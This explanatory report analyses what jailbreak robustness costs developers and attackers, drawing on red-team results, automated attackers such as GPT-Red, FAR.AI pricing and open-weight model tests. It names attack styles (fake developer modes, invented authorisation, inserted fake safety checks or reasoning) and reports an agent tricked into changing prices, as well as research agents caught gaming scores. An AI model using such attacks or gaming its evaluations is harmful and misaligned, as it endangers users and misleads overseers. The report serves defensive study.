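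Anthropic considered the bypass minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* described the vulnerabilities as simple and already known. Anthropic later reported that weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same ones. All eight models it tested on the exploit demonstration could reproduce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model.

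Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and wrote, "It's not a jailbreak," in a post quoted in Ma's *‘It’s not a jailbreak’* (2026). She thought the researchers had asked the kind of questions that defenders need a model to answer. Anthropic had given her the report, so she wasn't a reviewer chosen by both sides. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter against the restrictions, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The letter shows wide opposition to the government's response but is weaker evidence about the bypass itself.

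The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* gives the best argument for the government's concern. Anthropic had decided that Mythos 5 was too dangerous to release publicly, and only safeguards separated Fable 5 from Mythos 5. If those safeguards were easy to get around, the government had reason to worry regardless of what the Amazon researchers had found so far.

Anthropic has the stronger case on the finding itself, because it named the models it tested and anyone with the report could repeat the comparison. Weaker models can find the same flaws, but that doesn't show whether the technique could have got something worse out of Fable 5. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the model's unique abilities, and that CAISI researchers found both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

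For a developer planning its costs, the disagreement over the bypass's severity matters as much as who was right. Testers had found no universal jailbreak in thousands of hours, but the model was still withdrawn from the market over a narrow bypass.

### What has to be done again

Anthropic can reuse much of what it built for Fable 5, including the categories of harm, the test tasks and the software that generates training examples. But someone still has to confirm that each new attack works and judge how dangerous it is. The developer then has to collect examples, retrain the classifier and check that harmless requests still get through.

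Some of this work also has to be repeated for each new model. When Anthropic put Fable 5's safeguards on Opus 4.8 for the public contest, it could reuse the classifier but had to train a new probe.

Rules can need revision even without a new attack. The rewrite of Fable 5's biology rules, for example, took Anthropic several weeks.

False alarms take time too. In another case from June 2026, a researcher published what looked like dangerous answers from Fable 5. Anthropic examined them and concluded that some hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, public information, according to SecurityWeek. It also reviewed recent usage for signs that anyone had actually jailbroken the model.

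Anthropic's commitments after the suspension carry continuing costs. It announced a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, and a programme on the bug-bounty platform HackerOne where researchers can submit them. It also promised dedicated staff and computing power for joint work with the government. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly wrote in a letter that Anthropic had also agreed to look for security risks, fix them and report malicious activity, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*.

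Labour like this could become the largest part of a newcomer's costs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer spends $75 million training a model and $750,000 on expert safety work (5,000 hours at $150 an hour), or 1% as much. If the cost of training a model to the same capability falls sixfold a year, it will be about $350,000 after three years. The same safety work, at the same wage, would then cost more than twice as much as the training. The newcomer could save hours by reusing other developers' tests and data, but it would have to cut the hours sixfold every year for safety costs to fall as fast as training costs.

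### OpenAI's automated attacker

OpenAI wrote in *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* that earlier automated red-teamers were of limited use because they tended to repeat known attacks or invent new ones that didn't work. In July 2026, the company introduced a much stronger one in *GPT‑Red*.

GPT-Red is a language model that OpenAI trained to attack other models, mainly with prompt injections. It sends an attack, observes the response and tries again. During training, OpenAI rewarded it for making defending models fail. OpenAI trained the defending models at the same time, rewarding them for resisting the attack and finishing their original task. As they improved, GPT-Red had to find better attacks. OpenAI used about as much compute for this as for some of its largest post-training runs, which follow a model's initial training on text.

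OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human red-teamers on prompt-injection scenarios that GPT-Red hadn't trained on. GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the humans. GPT-Red also attacked a real AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the machine to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order an item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50 too, and cancel another customer's order.

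OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. On the company's hardest test of one kind of prompt injection, GPT-5.6 Sol failed a sixth as often as OpenAI's best model from four months earlier. It failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's attacks of that kind. OpenAI found no loss of general capability and reports that the model didn't achieve these results by refusing legitimate requests.

The 0.05% is the least informative of these figures, because GPT-5.6 had trained against the same attacker. A different attacker might do much better, as Nasr and colleagues found when they adapted attacks to published defences. More encouragingly, an early version of GPT-Red discovered a new type of attack, which inserts text that looks like the model's own reasoning. It could work 95% of the time or more on GPT-5.1, but worked less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. So an automated attacker can find new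 weaknesses as well as repeat old attacks. However, a failure rate near 10% would still be high for a model with access to someone's email.

None of these results gives the cost of a fixed level of robustness at two dates. The sixfold drop in failures came with a large increase in compute, so it isn't a sixfold saving. GPT-Red replaces some human labour with compute, which should get cheaper over time. OpenAI can also reuse it on later models, although it plans to keep training stronger versions and to continue human and outside testing.

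It's also unclear how well the method would work for jailbreaks. A computer can easily check whether an agent changed a price or uploaded a file, but checking whether instructions for a weapon would work is much harder. An attacker trained against a poor judge would learn to produce answers that only look dangerous. Nguyen and colleagues' translated requests showed how wrong a poor judge can be.

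Hacking tasks are easier to check, and Anthropic does automate jailbreaking for them. Its red-teamer is a version of Claude Opus 4.7 without refusal training. It has up to 400 turns to break a task into harmless-looking pieces, and it can back up and try again when a classifier blocks it. Anthropic uses automated attacks like these to improve its classifiers' training data.

### Automated safety researchers

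AI can also look for better defences. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used Claude Opus 4.8 to design training methods for small open-weight models. They covered ten kinds of failure:

- jailbreaks and prompt injection
- deception, hallucination, sycophancy (agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs) and concealing uncertainty
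- power-seeking and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored)
- social bias and privacy violations

For each failure, five AI agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor and received a score. The agents could see one another's results and build on them. For jailbreaks, the target was Phi-4-mini, and the tests wrapped harmful requests in gibberish or a role-play persona, or reworded them.

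The researchers scored each test by how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

closed fraction = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that resists 60% of attacks before training and 90% after has closed 0.30 / 0.40, or 75%, of the gap to full resistance. The overall score was the geometric mean across tests, so an agent whose method fixed role-play attacks but made no progress on another type of attack scored zero overall.

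For all ten failures, the agents' top method beat the untrained model on a further test the agents had never seen. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 safety researchers spent up to eight hours each proposing methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't help.

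Model fees came to about $4 an hour per agent, and the human researchers earned $150 an hour. At those rates, a 48-hour run with five agents costs $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight-hour day. The roughly 150 methods in a typical run would need another 75 hours on a graphics processor, which would cost about $225 at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour.

The comparison favored the agents because they could test and improve their methods, while the humans had to submit an idea without trying it. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 noisy scores, which makes it look somewhat better than it was. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the comparison as a direct contest between humans and AI.

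For jailbreaks, the larger problem is that the attacks came from fixed tests, and no expert spent days trying to defeat the finished model. The result therefore doesn't show that the agents can cheaply produce the kind of robustness Anthropic paid for with Fable 5. The main experiments also checked general capability only with tests of maths, college-level knowledge and instruction following, which would probably not reveal whether a model had started refusing harmless questions that sound dangerous.

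A later experiment did check for false refusals. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours choosing training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, targeting all ten failures. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The winning method used only about 2,400 examples, although the early version had already received some safety training. This is decent evidence that AI can do much of the routine work of safety training on a leading model, but the experiment didn't cover the classifiers that provide most of the protection against determined attackers.

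### What people still do

The agents needed people to choose the tests. When Chen and colleagues let them optimise against only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise. A new kind of jailbreak has no benchmark at first, so someone has to notice it and build one. The agents also needed supervision. Other AI models monitored them and caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance. People still had to set the rules for this monitoring and would have to catch whatever it missed.

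Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, worry most about research whose quality is hard to judge. An AI doing this research could make systematic errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice, even if it isn't trying to deceive anyone, and the developer would be confident in an unsafe model. A jailbreak benchmark reduces this risk because it gives a definite score. But someone still has to judge whether the benchmark represents what real attackers will do, and if they misjudge that, every score on it could be misleading.

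The Amazon case depended on judgements of this kind. People could agree on what Fable 5 had produced and still disagree about whether defenders should have access to it, how much it would help an attacker and whether the finding justified a shutdown. Better automated testing would have found the bypass sooner, but Anthropic and the government would still have had to decide those questions.

Newcomers can reuse some of this human work. Anthropic has published its lists of what Fable 5 should block and allow, and Chen and colleagues have released their code and benchmarks. OpenAI has not released GPT-Red, which it uses to harden its own products, because the model could also be used to attack other companies' products.

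## How much does it cost an attacker to break a current model?

The cost depends mostly on which model the attacker picks. In July 2026, FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 at an average cost of about $58. The same search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,200. But specialists at the UK AI Security Institute got at least partly past the safeguards on both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 within hours.

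### Expert hours

The Institute measures how long its own red-teamers take to find a universal jailbreak. It defines this as an attack that gets a model to answer harmful requests at a high rate, and nearly as accurately as a similar model with no safeguards. By late 2025 the Institute had found one for every system it had tested.

Its 10-minute and 7-hour results both concern biological misuse. In the first test, the red-teamer only had to find and apply an attack that was already public. In the second, on a model released six months later, the red-teamer had to invent a new one. Much of the 40-fold increase is therefore the extra time needed to invent an attack instead of finding one. If the new attack became public and the developer didn't patch it, the next attacker might need only minutes.

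Biology is also one of the best-defended subjects. Davies (2025) reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that the UK AI Security Institute needed 5 hours to get past safeguards against biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content. The Institute points out that some safeguards, such as extra monitoring models, cover only one subject.

In April 2026 the Institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to The Decoder, the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had identified, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept the Institute from checking whether the final version worked.

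GPT-5.6 did no better in testing before its July launch. The security vendor Penligent, citing OpenAI's system card, reports that the Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated these attacks, but the Institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

OpenAI had also searched for universal jailbreaks itself. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the automated searches used over 700,000 hours on A100-class chips, which would cost just over $1 million at an assumed $1.50 an hour. By comparison, a specialist paid $150 an hour costs $1,200 for an eight-hour day. This comparison overstates the attacker's advantage a little, because OpenAI's searches had presumably already removed many of the easier jailbreaks.

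| Model | Subject | Expert time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading model, 2024–25 | Biology | 10 minutes | Universal jailbreak, already public |
| Leading model, six months later | Biology | Over 7 hours | New universal jailbreak |
| GPT-5.5 | Cyber | 6 hours | Universal jailbreak, including tasks with several steps |
| Fable 5 | Cyber | A few hours | Answers to single questions |
| Fable 5 | Cyber | About 2 more days | Some steps of longer attacks |
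| GPT-5.6, before launch | Cyber | Hours, in some cases | Universal jailbreaks, including long tasks |

These times don't form a trend. The later tests cover a different subject and longer tasks, and the testers' tools have improved. CNAS argues that an automated technique the Institute developed in February 2026 made jailbreaks easier to find.

The Institute also gets help that an ordinary attacker lacks. When it tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI provided unreleased prototypes, models with some guardrails removed, and access to its safety monitors' reasoning. OpenAI also switched off some safeguards so that the testers could study others separately. An equally skilled outsider would probably have needed more time.

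### Two findings about Fable 5

Anthropic reports in the Fable 5 system card that about 1,000 hours of public bounty testing produced no universal jailbreak. The Institute reports in the same document that its red-teamers had a jailbreak within a few hours. Both statements can be true because the two groups had different goals.

For cybersecurity, Anthropic calls a jailbreak universal if it unlocks most or all cyber tasks at once. Some of its test tasks require the model to run many commands and react to the results. The Institute's first jailbreak only got answers to single questions about topics such as finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, the red-teamers could sometimes get Fable 5 through several steps of an attack but couldn't reliably get it to finish a long task. They were still trying when the model launched, so the finding of "no universal jailbreak"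 is only current as of June 9.

The bounty hunters also worked under tighter limits. They couldn't connect their own programs directly to the model, which ruled out heavily automated attacks, and they couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after a classifier blocked them. They found two jailbreaks, each of which worked on only one task, and both tasks were simpler and had more legitimate uses.

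Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, got further with Claude Opus 4.8 behind similar safeguards. It made the model exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser, but needed five days to adapt its method from an earlier version of the safeguards to the launch version. The Institute's February technique may have made jailbreaks easier to find in general, as CNAS argues, but Trajectory Labs spent about five days on it without finding a universal jailbreak for this system.

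Anthropic expects the classifiers to hold up against top experts for several days of continuous attack. The Institute's results roughly match that for long tasks but not for single questions. The mismatch on single questions matters more for weapons than for network attacks, because a novice trying to make a weapon could gain a lot from answers alone, whereas someone attacking a company's network gains most from a model that does the work itself.

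The Institute cautions against comparing its times for Fable 5 with those for other models. It had a short testing window and had to adapt its methods to long tasks as it went.

### What FAR.AI got for its money

The time needed to break a model varies from expert to expert. Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI instead ran the same attacks on several models and recorded what they spent.

A program assembled 1,000 of the 1,500 initial candidate jailbreaks at random from FAR.AI's building blocks, and an experienced red-teamer designed the other 500. The harmful requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Each domain had 72 requests, half of them technical questions and half plainly malicious ones.

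Running every candidate on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers tested in three stages. They first tried each candidate on 8 requests per domain. If it succeeded on at least half in a domain, they tried it on 24 more there, and if it succeeded on half of those, they tried it on the full set of 72. They counted a candidate as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the full set in any domain.

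| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert candidates | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Average price by random search | $58 | $278 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

The expert's candidates worked much more often than the random ones, at 77% versus about 6% on Grok 4.5 and 46% versus about 2% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The prices apply only to the random search, so someone who knows what tends to work could probably pay less in model fees.

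When the researchers asked each of the 180 technical questions ten times without a jailbreak, Grok 4.5 gave a harmful answer to 15 of them at least once. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol each gave a harmful answer to one, and Fable 5 gave none.

The counts of universal jailbreaks are probably too low. A language model graded the responses, and in a check against human labels it missed 23.6% of the successful attacks and counted 2.3% of the failed ones as successes. If the misses were spread evenly across jailbreaks, one that worked on 95% of requests would score about 73% and would not count as universal.

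The $58 is an average. FAR.AI spent roughly $3,700 attacking Grok 4.5 with random candidates and found 63 universal jailbreaks. Each was universal in at least one domain, but none was universal in biology. The full results therefore don't support FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which describes $58 as enough to develop an attack that worked across every domain.

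### The price of a first success

A real attacker needs only one jailbreak and can stop after finding it. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate the expected cost of the first success:

cost ≈ price per attempt × candidates tried × attempts per candidate

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each attempt costs 5 cents and one candidate jailbreak in 50 is universal, so the attacker has to try 50 candidates on average. FAR.AI calculates that confirming a candidate takes 103 attempts, which is enough to tell a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time with reasonable confidence. Testing each of the 50 candidates that many times would cost about $258.

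A more careful attacker would first try each candidate on 8 requests. If a tenth of the candidates pass and go on to the other 95 attempts, the average is 8 + 0.1 × 95, or 17.5 attempts per candidate, and the expected cost falls to about $44.

FAR.AI's full formula also raises the price when the working candidates are near-copies, on the grounds that ten versions of one idea are a single weakness. This correction makes most sense for an attacker who assembles a new set of candidates. An attacker who draws at random from FAR.AI's own set has the same chance of picking a working candidate whether or not the ten that work are similar.

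| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 |
| Biological | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

The formula's estimates can be much higher than the simple averages. For example, a cyber jailbreak for Grok 4.5 costs $206 by the formula but $24 on average, partly because the formula gives less weight to jailbreaks that barely pass and penalises near-copies.

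The cost also depends on the attacker's method. Without the 8-request screen, a chemical jailbreak for Grok 4.5 costs $719 instead of $102, and a cyber jailbreak for Gemini 3.1 Pro costs about $6,200 instead of $581. The order of the models stayed the same whenever FAR.AI varied its assumptions, so the ranking is more reliable than the dollar figures.

### When the search finds nothing

If none of the candidates in a random sample of 1,000 work, we can be 95% confident that no more than about 3 in 1,000 of all possible candidates do. If 1% worked, the sample would almost certainly include at least one. More generally, if p is the share that work, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)^1000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.003.

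At that rate, an attacker would have to try at least 333 candidates on average. If each test cost a hypothetical $40, the expected cost would be at least $13,300. FAR.AI used this kind of reasoning to get its lower bound of $14,200.

The bound applies to the average cost, so a lucky attacker could still succeed on the first try. The bound also depends on the size of the test. If FAR.AI tried ten times as many candidates and again found nothing, the bound would rise about tenfold even though the safeguards hadn't changed. FAR.AI gives the same bound for biology on Grok 4.5 as for every domain on Fable 5, so the bound can't show which of these is harder to break.

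The most serious limit is that FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses. It expects these to be especially effective against the most robust models, but running them on so many candidates and requests would have been too expensive. If a specialist can break GPT-5.6 in a day, the attack would cost about $1,200 in wages, less than a tenth of FAR.AI's lower bound.

FAR.AI's result could still be right. FAR.AI tested the released model, after OpenAI had mitigated the attacks the Institute reported, and it tested single requests with at most a scripted follow-up instead of long tasks. The $14,200 is a lower bound on the cost of one crude method, and a skilled attacker would use a better one.

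FAR.AI regards its prices as a measure of relative difficulty, not as market prices. An attacker without FAR.AI's toolkit would have to build one and would pay more. The formula also leaves out the cost of losing accounts, even though sending thousands of harmful requests gives an operator many chances to notice the attacker.

### Counting operations instead of dollars

Ehghaghi and colleagues count arithmetic operations, so their measure doesn't depend on providers' prices. Security researchers have long judged systems similarly, by the amount of work needed to break them.

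Running a model with N parameters on L tokens takes about 2NL operations. Ehghaghi and colleagues add up the operations in each step of an attack, including those of any second model used to help write it. They then record the average number of operations per request once the attack has succeeded on half of the requests. If an attack breaks one model on the first attempt and another on the tenth, both have a 100% attack success rate after ten attempts, but breaking the second took about ten times as much computation.

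On the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, the GCG attack, which uses gibberish text, needed about 400 trillion operations per request, while ready-made templates needed about 23 trillion. The templates also succeeded more often, so an attacker who has them has no reason to use GCG on this model. A defence that increases only the compute needed for GCG wouldn't increase the compute that attacker needs.

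The same problem appears in a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training. The training raised the computation needed by 43% for an attack written by another model but by only 16% for templates, which already needed less. An attacker using the least demanding of the three methods tested therefore needed 16% more computation. GCG became more effective, reaching a 50% success rate within ten steps on the version with extra safety training but not on the original. Attacks took about five times as much computation for harassment requests as for cybercrime requests.

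These amounts of computation cost very little. A GCG run on 200 requests took 3 to 10 hours on one graphics processor. At an assumed rental price of $1 an hour, that is 1.5 to 5 cents per request. For models this small, an attacker's main obstacle is probably learning which methods to use.

The method would be harder to apply to leading models. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested open-weight models with at most 8 billion parameters and no separate classifiers. Developers of closed models often keep parameter counts secret, so outsiders can't calculate how many operations an attack takes.

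### Attacks run by other models

An automated attacker may pay for access to the target, a model that writes the attacks and another that judges the results. Since the price of a given capability falls five- to tenfold a year, the writing and judging should get cheaper at about that rate. Better models can also replace some of the attacker's expertise.

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested three Anthropic models against such an attacker. He used uncensored open-weight models running on local graphics processors, with no human expert. The 7,826 harmful requests ranged from copyright infringement to cyberattacks. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five AI judges, each from a different company, rated the response harmful.

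| Type of automated attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best method, using the target's responses | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| One attempt, without feedback | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Fixed templates | 0.2% | 0.04% | Not tested |

Successful attacks usually needed only one or two rounds of revision. The low success rate for templates fits FAR.AI's failure to break Fable 5 with fixed attacks. The higher rate for the best method shows that testing only fixed attacks misses some vulnerabilities.

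A 5% success rate gives an attacker occasional answers, which are much less useful than a universal jailbreak to someone who needs help with every step of a project. Many of the requests also fell outside the subjects that Anthropic guards most closely. On exploit development, one of the guarded subjects, the success rate was close to zero for both Fable models.

Franco attacked the two older models with Qwen3-32B and Fable 5.1 with the newer Qwen3.8-27B. Because both the attacker and the target changed, the results don't show whether Fable 5.1's higher rates came from a stronger attacker or a weaker target. Running both attackers against the same target would answer that.

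Anthropic tested three of its own models against the same attacker, an automated red-teamer built on Claude Opus 4.7. The attacker completed 73% of a set of short cyber tasks against Opus 4.7 with its normal safeguards, 57% against Opus 4.8 and 5% against Fable 5. The drop is good evidence that the newer safeguards were stronger against that attacker, but it doesn't show how a better attacker would do.

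Attackers can also use a weakly protected model to prepare attacks on a stronger one. FAR.AI used a jailbroken open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to draft harmful requests and the answer keys for grading responses. FAR.AI used other open-weight models to rate the technical requests because closed models often refused to do so.

Ehghaghi and colleagues found another way attackers might use less computation. Attacks they developed on a model with 0.5 billion parameters worked on 15% of requests to a different model with 8 billion. The attacker avoids a computationally intensive search on the larger model, but using more computation on the smaller one soon stopped helping.

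So there are good reasons to expect cheaper and better models to lower attackers' costs, but these experiments don't show by how much each year.

### Do jailbroken answers keep their quality?

A jailbreak is less valuable if it makes the model worse at the task. Nikolić and colleagues called this loss of performance the "jailbreak tax" in a 2025 paper. Attacks disguised to get past Anthropic's classifiers lowered Claude Opus 4's score on science questions by at least a third.

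But the tax may be shrinking. According to Timm and colleagues, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, a 2026 paper by Zhu and colleagues, found that it disappears as models become more capable. The Institute's results also suggest a shrinking tax. The answers it got through jailbreaks were nearly as accurate as those of comparable models without safeguards. Penligent reports that the Institute's jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 appeared to preserve the model's performance on public hacking benchmarks.

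One possible explanation for all these results is that a good classifier forces attackers to disguise the request or the answer, and more capable models handle these disguises better. If so, each successful jailbreak becomes more useful as models become more capable, even if finding one takes as many attempts as before.

FAR.AI checked that answers were detailed and relevant, but not that they were correct. If a novice paid $58 for a jailbreak and half the answers were wrong, they might not be able to tell which ones. An expert could check the answers but would also need less help.

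### Why price is not harm

Anthropic's draft severity scale helps to show what these prices leave out. It covers only cyber jailbreaks, and Anthropic scores each one on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth** is how many kinds of target or task it works on.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill with AI it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack.
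- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

The scores add up to an overall level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak gets level 0 however broad or easy to find it is. Reviewers can raise the calculated level, for example when no fix is likely soon, but they can't lower it.

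FAR.AI's price mainly measures discoverability, and its 75% threshold guarantees some breadth, but the price doesn't reflect capability gain. A $58 cyber jailbreak for Grok 4.5 would get level 0 if its answers gave an attacker nothing beyond what public tools or other models already provide. A jailbreak for a more capable model could cost a hundred times as much to find and still be better value for a serious attacker.

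A jailbreak's discoverability can also change quickly. It scores 0 on that axis if finding it takes months of specialist work or if a trusted researcher keeps it confidential, but it gets the full score once someone publishes it. FAR.AI's prices and most of the Institute's hours measure what the first person to find a jailbreak spends. If finding one costs $14,200 and 100 people share it, the cost is $142 each.

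CNAS proposes similar axes but adds "depth", which is whether a jailbreak works for a single question, a conversation or a long autonomous task. Anthropic has no separate axis for depth, although depth is the main difference between what the Institute achieved with Fable 5 and what Anthropic would call universal.

Anthropic reports finding no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1. If "critical" refers to the top level of its draft severity scale, this claim is weaker than "no universal jailbreak", because a jailbreak could work on most tasks and still be rated below critical.

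Capability gain is also the hardest axis to score impartially, and Anthropic and the government disagreed about it in June. It changes as models improve. Even if the cost of finding a jailbreak stays the same, the jailbreak becomes more serious if the next model can do more, and less serious once attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Open-weight models are usually two to ten months behind, so the second change can come quickly.

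## Do models that catch up in capability also catch up in robustness?

Models that catch up in capability usually don't catch up in robustness, or at least not on the same schedule. A model can match the previous year's leaders in science and coding and still be vulnerable to a jailbreak that someone posted online for its predecessor. Public weights can't fully explain the differences in robustness, because some open-weight models resist attacks fairly well and some closed models don't. The differences seem to depend mostly on how much effort each developer puts into safeguards and on what it wants its models to refuse.

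### What an R² of 0.097 means

The UK AI Security Institute found that a model's capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in robustness. The data come from a public contest in March and April 2025, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), a paper from the Institute and Gray Swan. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break rules in 44 simulated jobs. In one job, the model was a shopping assistant that had been told its customer was 14, and the attacker had to make it buy a gun. The researchers then picked 4,700 successful attacks and replayed them on 19 models, including two that hadn't been in the contest.

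The Institute plotted the average success rate of these attacks against each model's score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. R² measures how well a straight line through such a plot fits:

R² = 1 − (variation left around the line / total variation)

R² ranges from 0, when capability doesn't help predict robustness, to 1, when every model falls exactly on the fitted line. An R² of 0.097 corresponds to a correlation of about −0.31 between capability and attack success, so more capable models were slightly harder to attack.

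That estimate is imprecise because it is based on so few models. If the plot includes all 19, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.67 to 0.17, and capability could explain anything from none of the variation to almost half. Comparisons between individual models are more persuasive. According to the paper, o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capabilities but very different attack success rates, and GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o but not proportionately more robust.

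The contest also differed a little from a test of jailbreaks that seek help with weapons, because many of the attacks were prompt injections. These succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat.

More capability can even help the attacker. The Institute gives the example of an attacker who talks to a model in an encoding that a weaker monitoring model can't read.

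### Followers as shipped

A correlation across models at one time doesn't show what happens when a follower catches up, so it helps to look at the followers. Anyone can remove refusals from an open-weight model by changing its weights, but the tests below were run on models with unmodified weights.

DeepSeek's models have been easy to jailbreak since early 2025, when researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 common jailbreak prompts on DeepSeek-R1 and all 50 worked (Fortune, 2025). By May 2026 a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, refused every plainly worded harmful request that FAR.AI tried. But Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) report in *Security Stress Test* that three simple attacks got past the model's safeguards 98% to 100% of the time in every subject they tested.

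| Attack on DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Attacker's time | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Public jailbreak that simulates a developer test mode | 15 minutes | 100% |
| Invented user with special authorisation | 45 minutes | 99.6% |
| Fake safety check inserted at the start of the model's answer | 150 minutes | 99.6% |

A jailbreak for DeepSeek-V3.2 that had circulated on social media worked without changes on the next model, V4-Pro. The jailbroken V4-Pro kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

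CAISI estimated that V4-Pro was about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026, which puts it roughly level with the best models of August 2025. By then, as Timm and colleagues point out, both Anthropic and OpenAI had put layered safeguards around some of their models. V4-Pro had therefore roughly caught up with those models in capability but not in protection.

FAR.AI attacked V4-Pro through DeepSeek's own service, so the model's public weights don't explain this result. DeepSeek could have run a classifier there, or at least blocked a jailbreak that was already public.

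UK AISI and CAISI report that the safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations. It needed no jailbreak for some tasks, and resistance to jailbreaks is of little use on tasks that a model will do anyway. The assessment doesn't compare refusals between models, because the evaluators were testing capability and switched off the extra safeguards on the American models to do so.

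The results for GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, are more mixed. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested the model with 30 clearly malicious cyber requests and 30 public jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests even with the jailbreak that worked best on it, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused on ten tasks that involved building a working exploit. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did, though fewer than the other Chinese models tested. CAISI ran the American models with their classifiers on and GLM-5.2 without any, as a user who downloaded it would.

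A larger test of cyber misuse found a wide gap between open and closed models. In September 2026, Scale AI ran 1,849 single-message prompts on six models (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026, *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*). People wrote the prompts, using 20 tactics to get the models to cooperate. A language model counted an answer as a violation if it was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. The leading open-weight model produced violations on 44% of the prompts, compared with under 16% for every closed frontier model and under 1% for the best two.

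Scale sells this kind of testing, and outsiders can't check its result because it didn't name the models. The closed models also varied widely. If the worst of them had a violation rate close to 16%, it produced at least 16 times as many violations as either of the best two, while the open-weight model produced less than three times as many as the worst closed model.

### Open-weight models that do better

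F5 Labs (2026), the research arm of the security company F5, ranks models on capability and on resistance to common jailbreaks and prompt injections. In August 2026, it had 31 entries, and four of the top ten for capability were open-weight models.

| Open-weight model | Capability rank | Security rank |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 4 | 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 6 | 28 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 9 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 10 | 22 |

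MiniMax-M3 shows that an open-weight model can be near the top on both capability and security. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra did even better on security the month before, when F5 Labs' *Adversarial Tales* (2026) ranked it fourth, ahead of the flagship models from OpenAI and Google. But its capability was middling, so it is a weaker example of a model that has caught up on both.

These ranks are only a rough guide. F5's security score for Grok 4.3 rose from 16.25 in July to 70.28 in August, which suggests that the test changed more than the model. Comparisons are more reliable within one month than between months.

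Cisco's *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025) tested eight open-weight models against attacks in single messages and in longer conversations. Using only open-weight models helps to separate the effects of training from those of outside safeguards.

| Model | Single message | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Google Gemma 3 1B | 15% | 26% |
| OpenAI gpt-oss-20b | 6% | 40% |
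| Z.ai GLM-4.5-Air | 7% | 48% |
| Microsoft Phi-4 | 6% | 54% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18% | 80% |
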